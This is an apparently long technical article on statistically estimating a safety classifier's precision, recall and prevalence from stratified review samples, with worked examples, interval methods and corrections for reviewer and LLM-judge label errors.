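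Reviewers' access to evidence must not depend on whether the classifier flagged a conversation. If a company let reviewers look up account history only for flagged conversations, they would be more likely to uncover hidden violations there than in unflagged ones, and recall would look too high. Tyukavina and colleagues recommend using the same source of evidence for every unit where possible. If users delete sampled conversations before review, the assessor should count the verdicts as missing instead of quietly replacing the conversations.

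Privacy limits research on reviewer agreement too. Both mental health studies used invented users, and the clinicians had mixed views on how realistic the ones they reviewed were. Real conversations may be vaguer and depend more on context, so reviewers could agree less often on them.

Reviewers' welfare matters for its own sake, and ignoring it can also make the measurement less accurate. If reviewers can skip distressing conversations, most of the conversations left without a verdict will be violations. The service should let reviewers skip, but pass each skipped conversation to someone else with the classifier's flag still hidden. Daily limits on disturbing material slow the review of the worst categories, so the schedule has to allow for late verdicts.

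Tools that protect reviewers can interfere with labelling. *HateBuffer* (2025) proposes modifying hateful text to protect moderators. A softened version may not show whether the original violated the policy, so reviewers need a way to see the original when the decision depends on it. Warnings can reveal which conversations the classifier flagged if they appear only on those it scored highly. A general warning for the whole queue, with every image blurred until the reviewer opens it, avoids this.

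Mixing the strata also benefits the reviewers' welfare, because about 7% of the conversations in the mixed queue are violations, compared with 75% in a queue of flagged ones. However, reviewers have less warning of when the next violation will appear. Bentley and colleagues gave their raters access to mental health support even though the conversations were simulated, and people who read real conversations need it at least as much.

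## Calculating precision, recall and prevalence from the sample

Calculating precision, recall and prevalence from the 5,000 labels takes only arithmetic, but the formulas have to match the way the service drew the sample. They also assume that the labels are correct, so reviewers' mistakes would add further error.

### The stratified estimates

Let *N*ₕ be the number of conversations in stratum *h*, *n*ₕ the number labelled and *r*ₕ the number of violations found. The estimated number of violations in the stratum is

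*V*ₕ = *N*ₕ × *r*ₕ / *n*ₕ

| Stratum | Conversations | Labelled | Violations found | Each label stands for | Estimated violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20,000 | 400 | 300 | 50 | 15,000 |
| Near-miss | 180,000 | 600 | 30 | 300 | 9,000 |
| Clearly harmless | 9,800,000 | 4,000 | 2 | 2,450 | 4,900 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 5,000 | 332 | | 28,900 |

The last column gives a precision of 75% (15,000 / 20,000), a recall of 52% (15,000 / 28,900) and a prevalence of 0.29% (28,900 / 10,000,000).

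This is the standard stratified estimator from survey sampling. According to Olofsson, Card introduced it to satellite mapping in 1982, with equations and a worked example. Mappers were slow to adopt it. Only a few of the articles on mapping land change that two leading journals published between 2005 and 2010 addressed the bias and uncertainty of their area estimates.

### Three wrong answers from the same labels

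Precision involves only one stratum, so the raw share of 300 in 400 is already correct. Recall combines strata that the service sampled at very different rates, so the raw counts greatly overstate it. They give a recall of 90%, because the classifier had flagged 300 of the 332 violations that reviewers found. A flagged violation was 49 times as likely to enter the sample as one in the clearly harmless stratum, so the sample heavily over-represents the violations that the classifier caught.

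A subtler mistake is to weight the flagged and unflagged conversations correctly but pool the two unflagged strata. Reviewers found 32 violations in 4,600 unflagged conversations. Applying that rate to all 9,980,000 unflagged conversations gives about 69,400 missed violations and a recall of 18%. These figures are wrong because near misses are overrepresented among the 4,600. The mistake is easy to make with a formula that assumes one stratum per class, and Tyukavina and colleagues point out that the best-known formulas for map accuracy do. They also want error matrices to show estimated proportions of the whole map, since readers may be tempted to calculate ratios from raw counts.

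Another shortcut is to estimate recall from a prevalence figure the company already has. Wei and colleagues observe that dividing the number of takedowns by the total number of violations gives the recall of moderation, but this works only if every takedown was correct. On the example service, it would give 20,000 / 28,900, or 69%. Multiplying the 20,000 flags by the precision of 75% first leaves only the estimated 15,000 correct ones, which brings recall back to 52%.

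### Standard errors

The standard error of a stratum's estimate is

SE(*V*ₕ) = *N*ₕ × √(*p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ) / (*n*ₕ − 1))

where *p*ₕ is the violation rate among the labelled conversations, *r*ₕ / *n*ₕ. The service drew the three samples independently, so their variances add up.

| Stratum | Standard error | Variance, in millions | Share of total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 434 | 0.19 | 1.3% |
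| Near-miss | 1,603 | 2.57 | 17.4% |
| Clearly harmless | 3,464 | 12.00 | 81.3% |
| Total | 3,842 | 14.76 | 100% |

The usual 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If the service repeated the whole procedure many times, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true value. The interval runs from 21,400 to 36,400 for the total number of violations and from 0.21% to 0.36% for prevalence. Precision has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points and an interval from 71% to 79%.

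Recall needs one more step because it is a ratio of two estimates. Call the caught violations *A* and the missed ones *B*, so that recall is *A* / (*A* + *B*). With *A* at 15,000 and *B* at 13,900, another 1,000 missed violations would lower recall by about 1.8 points, and another 1,000 caught violations would raise it by about 1.7 points. The standard error of *B* is 3,817, which translates into 6.9 points of recall. The standard error of *A* is 434, which translates into 0.7 points. Squaring the two, adding them and taking the square root gives a standard error of 6.9 points. In symbols,

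SE(recall) = √(*B*² × Var(*A*) + *A*² × Var(*B*)) / (*A* + *B*)²

The resulting interval for recall runs from 38% to 65%.

*Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) derives this formula for lawsuits in which lawyers need to know what share of the relevant company records a search has found. Apart from small corrections for sample size, the formula is algebraically the same as the mappers' formula for producer's accuracy.

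Treating the 332 violations in the sample as independent trials with a success rate of 52% gives a standard error of 2.7 points, which is too small because it ignores how unequally the strata were sampled. In Webber's simulations of large document searches, 95% intervals of this kind contained the true recall only 70% of the time.

### Two conversations carry most of the uncertainty

Over 80% of the variance comes from the 2 violations that reviewers found among 4,000 clearly harmless conversations. Estimated recall would have been 57% if reviewers had found 1 and 48% if they had found 3.

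Because violations are so rare in this stratum, the number found in a sample almost exactly follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events. If the true average were 7.2 violations per 4,000 conversations, a sample of that size would contain 2 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. If the average were 0.24, it would contain 2 or more only 2.5% of the time. The exact 95% interval is therefore 0.24 to 7.2 violations per 4,000 conversations, or about 600 to 17,700 in the whole stratum. If the other two strata are held at their estimates, recall would be 61% with 600 violations in this stratum and 36% with 17,700.

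Doubling the clearly harmless sample to 8,000 would reduce the standard error of recall from 6.89 points to about 5.3. More labels in the other strata would hardly help. For example, doubling the flagged sample to 800 would reduce the standard error only to 6.87 points.

### The same calculation on a map

*Good Practices for Estimating Area and Assessing Accuracy of Land Change* (Olofsson, Foody and colleagues, 2013) works through a hypothetical map of forest change between 2000 and 2010. The map covers 10 million pixels (900,000 hectares) and shows 200,000 pixels (18,000 hectares) of deforestation. Three analysts check 640 pixels, sampled using the four map classes as strata.

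| Map class | Pixels on the map | Reference: deforestation | Reference: forest gain | Reference: stable forest | Reference: stable non-forest | Sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deforestation | 200,000 | 66 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 75 |
| Forest gain | 150,000 | 0 | 55 | 8 | 12 | 75 |
| Stable forest | 3,200,000 | 1 | 0 | 153 | 11 | 165 |
| Stable non-forest | 6,450,000 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 313 | 325 |

The first reference column gives an estimate of the true area of deforestation. Of the 75 sampled pixels that the map labels as deforestation, 66 are correct, which implies 176,000 correctly mapped pixels. The one deforested pixel found in mapped stable forest represents about 19,400 pixels, and the two found in mapped stable non-forest together represent about 39,700. The total is 235,086 pixels, or 21,158 hectares, 18% more than the map shows. The map wrongly labels 24,000 pixels as deforestation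 and misses about 59,000 deforested pixels. For forest gain, the correction lowers the area from 13,500 hectares on the map to 11,686.

The raw counts are as misleading here as they are for the example service. The map correctly labeled 66 of the 69 deforested pixels in the sample, or 96%, but its estimated producer's accuracy is 75%, plus or minus 21 percentage points.

The 95% interval for deforestation is 21,158 ± 6,158 hectares, or roughly 15,000 to 27,300. By the formula above, the three missed pixels account for about 95% of the variance. The interval includes the mapped 18,000 hectares, so this sample doesn't prove that the pixel count is too low. But the true area could be about 50% larger than the count, which can't be determined from the map alone. The evidence of an undercount is stronger for the example service, where the 20,000 flags fall below the entire interval for the number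 of violations.

### Why plus-or-minus intervals fail for rare counts

An interval of ±1.96 standard errors is reliable only if estimates scatter symmetrically around the truth and the standard error calculated from the sample is about right. Neither is true when reviewers find only a few violations. For the clearly harmless stratum, the formula gives 4,900 ± 6,800 violations, an interval that starts at minus 1,900.

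A sample with unusually few violations produces both a low estimate and a small standard error, so the interval is narrowest when the estimate is furthest below the true rate. This is a bigger problem than a negative lower limit, which is at least obviously wrong. If the true rate in the stratum were 2 in 4,000, reviewers would still have a 14% chance of finding no violations. The stratum would then contribute 0 ± 0, and the service would report a recall of 62.5% with an interval from 54% to 71%, which excludes the true recall of 52%. Across all possible samples, the usual interval for the total would contain the true value about 88% of the time instead of 95%, and nearly all the failures would make the classifier look better than it is.

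In Webber's simulated document searches with large collections and few relevant documents, the usual 95% interval contained the true recall 86% of the time on average. If the search returns every relevant document in the sample, this interval is 100% ± 0, however small the sample is. Webber warns that this gives people who evaluate their own search a reason to keep the sample small. The same incentive exists for safety classifiers. With 500 labels in the clearly harmless stratum instead of 4,000, the example service would have a 78% chance of finding no violations there and reporting the higher recall.

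Small samples also bias the estimate of recall upward, because underestimating the missed violations raises it by more than an equal overestimate lowers it. In one of Webber's examples, a search found 1,000 of 4,000 relevant documents, a recall of 25%. Estimates based on labeling 100 of the retrieved documents and 100 of the rest averaged 31%. On the example service, this bias is only about 1 percentage point.

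Liu found the same weakness in intervals for YouTube's prevalence estimates. Sampling by score makes it worse because low-scoring videos get fewer labels and so yield even fewer violations.

### Wilson-type intervals

The Wilson interval considers each possible violation rate in turn and keeps those under which the observed count would not be surprising. It takes the standard error from the rate under consideration, whereas the usual interval takes it from the observed rate. At a rate of 0.18%, for example, a sample of 4,000 would contain 7.3 violations on average, with a standard deviation of 2.7. A count of 2 is 1.96 standard deviations below that, so 0.18% is the upper limit. Any higher rate would make the count too surprising. The formula is

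(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence. The limits can't fall below zero, and for a rare event the upper limit is further from the estimate than the lower one. The table compares it with other intervals for the clearly harmless stratum. The recall column holds the other strata at their estimates.

| Method | Violations in the stratum if reviewers find 2 | Recall | Violations in the stratum if reviewers find 0 |
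|---|---|---|---|
| Usual plus-or-minus | −1,900 to 11,700 | 42% to 68% | 0 to 0 |
| Wilson | 1,300 to 17,800 | 36% to 59% | 0 to 9,400 |
| Exact Poisson | 600 to 17,700 | 36% to 61% | 0 to 9,000 |
| Half-count | 1,000 to 15,700 | 38% to 60% | 0 to 6,200 |

The half-count method adds half a violation and half a harmless conversation to the sample and calculates a range of plausible rates from the result. Exact intervals guarantee at least 95% coverage, so they are usually wider than necessary. For samples of 20, Webber gives an average coverage over all possible rates of 97.7% for an exact interval, 95.3% for Wilson's and 85.1% for the usual one.

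Adding more than half a violation can make the results less reliable. A popular correction adds two violations and two harmless items to each sample before applying the usual formula. On the example service, this would double the estimate for the clearly harmless stratum to 9,800 and move the centre of the recall interval from 52% to 44%. Webber found that this correction made intervals less reliable for large searches with few relevant documents. Liu rejected such corrections within each stratum for a similar reason, and used a stratified version of Wilson's interval in which the size of the addition depends on the width of the overall interval.

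These methods handle one stratum at a time, but an interval for recall must combine all three. Webber's recommended method does this by simulation. It draws a plausible number of violations for each stratum, given the labels and the half-count adjustment, then calculates recall from the three draws. After 40,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Average coverage was 95% in all the situations Webber tested, including the one where the usual interval had 86% coverage.

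On the example service, this method gives an interval of roughly 37% to 63%, close to the usual 38% to 65%. The two methods would differ more if reviewers had found no violations in the clearly harmless stratum. The simulated interval would then start at about 48% and include the true recall, while the usual one would start at 54% and exclude it. A service that publishes a figure every week should therefore choose its method before seeing the counts.

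### What zero errors in 100 labels shows

If a stratum's true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* labels is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 100 labels, this chance is 5% when *p* is 2.95%. Finding no errors in 100 labels therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 3%. A handy approximation for other sample sizes is 3/*n*. (The limit of 2.3% for Nepal's core forest corresponds to 90% confidence.)

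How useful this is depends on the size of the stratum. If reviewers checked 100 flagged conversations and all were violations, the classifier's precision would be at least 97%, a strong result for such a small sample. But if they checked 100 clearly harmless conversations and found no violations, the stratum could still contain about 290,000 violations, ten times the estimated total for the whole service. Recall could then be as low as 5%.

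Even if 4,000 labels turned up no violations, the stratum could still contain up to about 7,300. Lowering that upper limit to 1,000 would take over 29,000 labels with no violations.

### Weighting by inclusion probability

The stratified estimator is a special case of a more general rule, inverse-probability weighting. If conversation *i* had inclusion probability π*ᵢ*, it counts as 1/π*ᵢ* conversations, and the estimated total is

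Σ *y*ᵢ / π*ᵢ*

over the sampled conversations. Here *y*ᵢ is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. With the three probabilities of the example service, this gives 28,900 again. The rule also works when every unit has its own probability, as in Pinterest's weighted sample, where *y*ᵢ is the number of views of a violating post.

Engineers can use one sample to answer several questions, because *y*ᵢ can stand for anything the assessor can determine for each sampled conversation. Suppose they run a new classifier on the same 5,000 conversations, and it flags 285 of the 300 violations in the flagged stratum, 15 of the 30 near misses and neither of the other two. It would catch an estimated 285 × 50 + 15 × 300 = 18,750 violations, a recall of 65%. The strata still come from the old classifier, but they affect only the weights. Tyukavina and colleagues prefer formulas of this kind to ones built from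 the error matrix, because the matrix has led practitioners to think that the map's own labels enter the area estimate.

When a service selects each conversation independently at random, it can estimate the variance of the total by summing (1 − πᵢ)/πᵢ² over the violations found. A violation in the clearly harmless stratum adds 6.0 million, more than twice as much as the 30 near misses combined. The standard error of the total is about 3,930, slightly more than the 3,842 for fixed sample sizes, because the number of labels varies by chance.

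Dividing by the actual number of labels removes most of this extra error. Suppose the coin flips selected 430 flagged conversations instead of the expected 400, and 322 of them were violations. Multiplying 322 by 50 gives an estimate of 16,100 violations, which is too high because the sample was larger than expected. Multiplying the violation rate, 322/430, by the known 20,000 flags gives 14,977. Liu makes this correction for score groups, and mappers call it post-stratification. It requires the true size of each group, which the service's counters provide.

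### Sampling whole accounts

Cluster sampling, which here means reading every conversation from a random sample of accounts, can be quicker than reading scattered conversations and gives reviewers more context. It usually makes estimates less precise for the same number of labels, as Olofsson notes, because units in a cluster tend to resemble each other. An account that has misused the service once is more likely than others to have done it again, so its tenth conversation adds less information than the first conversation from another account.

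To calculate the variance correctly, the assessor treats the total number of violations in each sampled account as a single observation. Suppose a service gives each account a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection, reads every conversation in the selected accounts and finds 10 violations. The estimated total is 10,000 violations. If the 10 violations come from ten accounts, each account contributes 1² × 1,000² to the variance, and the standard error is about 3,200. If they all come from one account, that account contributes 10² × 1,000², and the standard error is about 10,000. An assessor who treated the conversations as separately selected would report about 3,200 in both cases.

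A service can draw a cluster sample by accident. If its software selects conversations by hashing account identifiers, it is sampling accounts, even if the resulting file has one row per conversation.

When the service selects conversations individually, the ordinary formulas hold, even if several of the sampled violations come from one account.

A compromise is to sample accounts and then a few conversations from each. If an account has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being selected and reviewers read 5 of its 50 conversations, each conversation they read has a weight of 10,000. This keeps the number of labels per account manageable, but a few heavily weighted violations can again dominate the total.

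### Languages and other subgroups

An accuracy figure for the whole service can hide the fact that the classifier works badly in one language. Tyukavina and colleagues similarly warn that the accuracy of global maps varies from place to place, so anyone using such a map for one country should assess it there first.

An assessor can estimate accuracy for a subgroup from the existing sample by keeping the same weights and counting only the subgroup's conversations. Suppose that in each stratum, a tenth of the example service's conversations and a tenth of the labelled ones are in Spanish.

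| Stratum | Spanish conversations labelled | Violations found | Weight | Estimated violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 24 | 50 | 1,200 |
| Near-miss | 60 | 6 | 300 | 1,800 |
| Clearly harmless | 400 | 0 | 2,450 | 0 |

The classifier's precision in Spanish is 24/40 = 60%, with a standard error of about 8 points. In other languages it is 276/360 = 77%. The difference is about twice its standard error, which is suggestive but not conclusive. If the company compares 20 languages, one of them could easily show a gap that large by chance.

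Estimated recall in Spanish is 1,200 / 3,000 = 40%, but this estimate is too imprecise to be of much use. If one of the 2 violations in the clearly harmless sample had been in Spanish, the estimate would have been 22%. Finding no violations among the 400 Spanish labels in that sample is compatible with a violation rate of up to about 0.75%, or 7,300 violations among the 980,000 Spanish conversations in that stratum. Recall could therefore be as low as 12%.

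If a company knows in advance that it will report on a language, it should make that language a separate stratum and give it enough labels. Olofsson and colleagues recommend the same for regions of a map when the budget allows. If reviewers labelled 4,000 clearly harmless Spanish conversations and still found no violations, the upper limit would fall from 7,300 violations to about 730. Recall in Spanish would then be at least 32%, with the other two strata held at their estimates. For languages too small to justify that many labels, the company can report precision with its interval and say that it can't estimate recall.

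## What errors in the reference labels do to the result

The calculations so far treat the reviewers' labels as correct. Suppose reviewers wrongly call one harmless conversation in 2,000 a violation. Even at that low error rate, they would make an average of two such mistakes in the 4,000 conversations sampled from the clearly harmless stratum, and they found only two violations there. If both were mistakes, the stratum's estimated violations would fall from 4,900 to zero, the total would fall from 28,900 to 24,000, and estimated recall would rise from 52% to 62.5%. Precision would hardly change, because the flagged sample contains only about 100 harmless conversations that reviewers could mislabel as violations.

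A bigger sample wouldn't help either. With four times as many labels of the same quality, the 95% interval for the total would narrow to roughly 25,100 to 32,700 and would usually exclude the true 24,000. Tyukavina and colleagues advise mappers to concentrate on better labelling once the bias from label errors exceeds the confidence interval.

### How label errors change measured prevalence

Two rates already used for the classifier also describe a reviewer's errors: recall, which is called sensitivity (*s*) in this context, and the false positive rate (*f*). If *P* is the true prevalence, reviewers correctly label *sP* of all traffic as violations and wrongly label *f*(1 − *P*). The measured prevalence is the sum:

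*M* = *sP* + *f*(1 − *P*)

When violations are rare, *f* matters much more than *s* because it applies to nearly all the traffic. Dobi and colleagues work through an example for Pinterest, where a language model assigns the labels. Suppose 1,000 of every million views go to violating content, a prevalence of 0.1%, and the labeller has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. It flags 900 of the 1,000 violating views and 999 of the other 999,000, so measured prevalence is 0.19%, nearly double the true figure. Missed violations can distort the result less, since a labeller that missed half of them and made no other errors would only halve the figure. Pinterest therefore tunes its instructions to the model mainly to reduce false positives, while requiring a minimum sensitivity.

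The two kinds of error cancel when *P* = *f* / (1 − *s* + *f*). With a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1 in 2,000, they cancel at a prevalence of 0.5%. Measured prevalence is too high when true prevalence is lower than that, as it is on the example service. Partial cancellation can make a labeller look more accurate than it is. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports on a model that checked whether recommended titles existed in a catalogue. The model's 8 false positives and 16 false negatives shifted the measured rate by only 4 percentage points.

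### The Rogan–Gladen correction

An assessor who knows *s* and *f* can work backwards to the true prevalence. Subtracting *f* from both sides of the equation gives *M* − *f* = *P*(*s* − *f*), so

*P* = (*M* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. It also works within each stratum. The table uses an assumed sensitivity of 90% and an assumed false positive rate of 1 in 2,000 throughout.

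| Stratum | Measured violation rate | Corrected rate | Corrected violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 75% | 83.3% | 16,700 |
| Near-miss | 5% | 5.5% | 9,900 |
| Clearly harmless | 0.05% | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 0.29% | 0.27% | 26,600 |

Precision rises to 83% and recall to 63%, while prevalence barely moves.

The correction gives a negative number whenever the measured rate is below *f*. If reviewers had found one violation in the clearly harmless sample instead of two, the corrected number for the stratum would be about −2,700. This can happen even when *f* is correct. If the stratum contained no violations and *f* were exactly 1 in 2,000, reviewers would still have a 41% chance of making fewer than two errors, which would produce a negative figure.

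Researchers often replace negative estimates with zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does when it estimates how often pairs of reviewers' comments are similar. This makes each estimate look sensible but biases the average upward. In a stratum with no violations, an assessor who did this every week would report an average of about 1,500 violations. It is better to keep the negative estimate when adding up the strata and to show the width of the interval.

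A bigger difficulty is that nobody knows *f* exactly. Dobi and colleagues give an approximate variance for the corrected figure:

Var(*P*) ≈ (Var(*M*) + *P*² Var(*s*) + (1 − *P*)² Var(*f*)) / (*s* − *f*)²

When violations are rare, *P*² is tiny, so uncertainty about sensitivity hardly affects the corrected total, while uncertainty about the false positive rate, *f*, carries over almost in full. The example service's corrected total would have a standard error of about 4,300 if the service knew both rates exactly, about 4,900 if it had estimated *f* from 10,000 conversations known to be harmless, and about 8,900 if it had used only 1,000. With a sample that small, though, the assessor would usually find no errors and wrongly conclude that *f* was zero.

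*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of pregnant women in East Africa in which 12 of 225 rapid HIV tests, or 5.3%, were positive. Correcting for the test's errors lowers the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. By the paper's formula, about 80% of the variance comes from uncertainty in the test's false positive rate, which another study had estimated from only 32 uninfected people. In the recommender study, where the false positive rate for one catalogue depended on three labels, three of the four corrected figures were negative.

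The correction also becomes unstable when *s* − *f* is small, because dividing by it magnifies every error in the numerator. Dividing by 0.9 increases errors by about a tenth, while dividing by 0.3 more than triples them. When *s* − *f* is zero, reviewers are as likely to flag a harmless conversation as a real violation, so their labels provide no information about prevalence.

Reviewers can come close to that on hard cases. *From Alarms to Probabilities* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a factory reviewer who listened to recordings of refrigerator compressors to check for faults. The test mixed 50 difficult recordings, 25 from units with planted faults and 25 from sound units. Among the recordings the reviewer could decide, the reviewer caught 19 of 21 faults but also called 11 of 19 sound units faulty, so *s* − *f* was only 0.33.

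Those rates can't be applied directly to ordinary production. The reviewer labelled 13.3% of the units without an alarm as faulty, and putting the hard-case rates into the formula would give an impossible corrected rate of −137%. Feng and colleagues instead allowed the false positive rate to differ between groups of units, and estimated that 4% to 10% of the units without an alarm were faulty. Safety reviewers' false positive rates probably also differ between groups of items. Dobi and colleagues report that their labeller's false positives are usually borderline material, so *f* is likely to be higher in the near-miss stratum than in the clearly harmless one.

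Correcting a figure with error rates measured on different material can make it less accurate than leaving it uncorrected. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) simulated a judge whose *s* − *f* was 0.3 on one model's answers and 0.6 on another's. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates increased the bias in the comparison between them. On real biology questions, the same method ranked the better model below the worse one with high confidence. A service would run this risk if it measured its reviewers' error rates on English text and used them to correct results for Spanish.

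Pinterest avoids part of the problem by estimating *s* and *f* on a subsample drawn by the same random design as the main sample. It corrects the published figure only when *f* is at least about a tenth of measured prevalence, or when the labeller's bias approaches the smallest change the company wants to detect. On the example service, a false positive rate of 1 in 2,000 would be 17% of measured prevalence, so the figure would need correcting.

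### Independent errors and shared errors

The effect on precision and recall also depends on whether reviewers and the classifier err on the same conversations. Their errors are independent if reviewers are as likely to err when the classifier is wrong as when it is right, both among true violations and among harmless conversations.

If the week really contained 28,900 violations and the classifier caught 15,000 of them, its precision would be 75% and its recall 52%. If reviewers with the error rates above labelled every conversation, they would miss 2,890 violations and wrongly label 4,985 other conversations as violations. The first table shows the result if the reviewers' errors are independent of the classifier's.

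| Independent errors | Labelled violation | Labelled harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 13,502 | 6,498 | 20,000 |
| Not flagged | 17,493 | 9,962,507 | 9,980,000 |

Measured precision falls to 68% and recall to 44%. The classifier is right about most conversations, so a random mistake by a reviewer usually turns an agreement into a disagreement, which the assessment counts as a classifier error.

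The second table has the same number of reviewer errors, but all of them fall on conversations that the classifier also got wrong.

| Shared errors | Labelled violation | Labelled harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 19,985 | 15 | 20,000 |
| Not flagged | 11,010 | 9,968,990 | 9,980,000 |

Precision now appears to be 99.9% and recall 64%. When the classifier and the reference label make the same mistake, it looks like a correct answer. Measured prevalence is 0.31% in both tables, so it can't be used to tell which kind of error is present.

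Map researchers have studied these effects in detail. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) simulated 1,000 cases, 100 of them positive, and a classifier that was right about 80% of each class. The reference labels were right about 90% of each class.

| Reference labels | Precision | Recall | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 31% | 80% | 10% |
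| Independent errors | 35% | 50% | 18% |
| Shared errors | 65% | 94% | 18% |

Measured precision rose slightly even when the reference errors were independent. Most of the classifier's flags were wrong, so the errors made 18 false flags look correct and only 8 correct flags look false. The rule that independent errors make accuracy look lower than it is therefore has exceptions, mainly for precision when the class is rare.

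In *Ground Truth in Classification Accuracy Assessment*, Foody (2024) tested a classifier that correctly labelled 85% of each class against reference labels that were 95% accurate. With independent errors, its measured recall dropped from 85% to 15% as the class became very rare. Almost all the positive reference labels were then errors, and the classifier flagged these mislabelled negatives at its false positive rate of 15%. With reference labels that were 86% accurate, a class covering 1% of the area appeared to cover 14.7%.

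Even excellent reference labels can distort the measured accuracy of a map if they share its errors. In one of Foody's scenarios, based on published error rates for a map of water, water covered 3% of the area. The reference labels missed under 4% of the water and mistook almost no land for water, yet shared errors raised the measured recall from 85% to nearly 89%.

Foody expects shared errors when the map and the reference labels come from similar evidence, and independent errors when the evidence differs, as when the reference labels come from a field visit. Safety reviewers and classifiers normally work from the same text. Both can miss harmful content in coded language, and both may label a harmless story harmful because it contains alarming words. Shared errors are therefore a serious possibility even when human reviewers never see the classifier's flag.

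The risk is clearer when a language model supplies the reference labels. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used models to grade other models' answers. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it marked wrong answers as correct when it would have given the same answer. The effect was often larger for models from the judge's own provider.

Errors that the reference labels share with one classifier can also determine which classifier appears most accurate. Tyukavina and colleagues describe a simulation with several maps and a separate set of reference labels for each. Half the errors in each set matched errors in its map. Each map appeared to be the most accurate when its own set of labels was used, although the maps' true accuracies differed by up to 13 percentage points. A company that compares two safety classifiers using labels from a model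 related to one of them could get a similar result.

### Why rechecking only the positives is not enough

Because so much depends on two conversations, an obvious remedy is to have an expert recheck every violation found among the unflagged conversations. On the example service, this takes only 32 extra reviews. It removes false alarms, but the expert never sees violations that the first reviewer labelled harmless.

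Suppose that only one of the two violations reviewers found in the clearly harmless sample is real, and that they missed one real violation among the other 3,998 conversations.

| | Violations counted in the sample | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 2 | 52% |
| After rechecking the positives | 1 | 57% |
| Truth | 2 | 52% |

The original errors happened to cancel, so correcting one of them made the estimate worse. In other cases the recheck would improve the estimate. But rechecking positives among unflagged conversations can only lower the count of missed violations, so it can only raise estimated recall.

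The bias is worse if the second reviewer is no better than the first. If each reviewer catches 90% of violations and an unflagged conversation counts as a violation only when both agree, the service counts 81% of the violations the classifier missed but 90% of those it flagged. Even with no false alarms, recall would appear to be 55% instead of 52%. Rechecking all 332 positives under the same rule avoids this imbalance.

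Discrepancy analysis, a related shortcut in medical research, retests only the patients on whom a new test and the reference test disagree. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, reports that experts generally advise against it because it gives biased estimates. Some modified versions also retest a sample of the patients on whom the tests agree, but the review says researchers have yet to establish whether this removes enough of the bias.

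Pinterest also rechecks labels selectively. When measured prevalence rises sharply, the company labels the same items again and sends experts the positives that most affect the estimate. This is a reasonable way to investigate a rise, since false positives cause most of the error when violations are rare, but it wouldn't reveal that the labeller had started to miss a new kind of violation.

### What the remedies cost

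| Remedy | Extra work on the example service | What it leaves uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Expert rechecks all positives | 332 reviews | Missed violations |
| Two or three labels for every conversation | 5,000 to 10,000 labels | Mistakes that reviewers share |
| Expert adjudicates a random subsample | A few hundred reviews | Most of the uncertainty about the clearly harmless stratum |
| Known violations planted in the queue | About 100 labels | Errors on violations unlike the planted ones |
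| Statistical model without a gold standard | At least two more labels per conversation | Mistakes that labellers share, unless the model describes them correctly |

Repeated labels work well against random mistakes. If three reviewers erred independently, taking the majority would raise sensitivity from 90% to 97% and cut the false positive rate from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 1.3 million. A third label is needed only when the first two disagree, so this would take closer to 5,000 labels than 10,000. In two policy areas at Pinterest, using the majority of three human reviews instead of a single review raised sensitivity by about 3 percentage points and lowered the false positive rate by 1.9 points in one area and 1.3 in the other.

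Repeats also show how inconsistent the reviewers are. This inconsistency makes a test look less accurate than it is, and *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* uses the kappa between experts' readings to correct for that. But repeats can't reveal a mistake that all the reviewers make. Tyukavina and colleagues cite a study of majority labels for maps in which the bias grew when interpreters' errors were more strongly correlated. The bias also grew when the strata differed more in size, and the example service's strata are extremely unequal.

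Language models make repeated labelling cheap, but they often make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten model judges choose the better of two responses. A panel of *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ is equivalent to about *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent judges. The average correlation was 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. On a safety dataset, three leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.60, which made them equivalent to 1.4. Their majority vote was right 68% of the time, no better than their individual average of 71%.

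Expert adjudication is meant to increase the accuracy of the labels rather than their number. In a simulation that Tyukavina and colleagues cite, 100 reference labels with 99% accuracy gave a better estimate of a map's overall accuracy than 10,000 labels with 95% accuracy. That result doesn't apply to rare misuse, where 100 labels are far too few to estimate recall, however accurate they are.

On the example service, an expert could efficiently check random subsamples of the labels in the flagged and near-miss strata, including the "harmless" labels. Labels in the clearly harmless stratum are much harder to check. If the expert reread 400 of the 3,998 conversations from that stratum that reviewers had labelled harmless and found no violations, the reviewers could still be missing up to about 73,000 violations in the whole stratum.

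An assessor can measure how many violations reviewers miss with less work by planting known violations in the queue, as Feng and colleagues did with compressor faults. If reviewers catch 90 of 100 planted violations, their estimated sensitivity is 90%, with a standard error of 3 points. After an expert checks the reviewers' positives and removes the false alarms, the assessor divides each stratum's count by the reviewers' sensitivity in that stratum. If sensitivity is the same in every stratum, it cancels out of recall. But violations that the classifier missed are probably harder for people to spot too. If reviewers caught 95% of violations among flagged conversations and only 70% among the rest, the correction would lower estimated recall from 52% to 44%. The planted violations should therefore include subtle ones that resemble the classifier's known misses.

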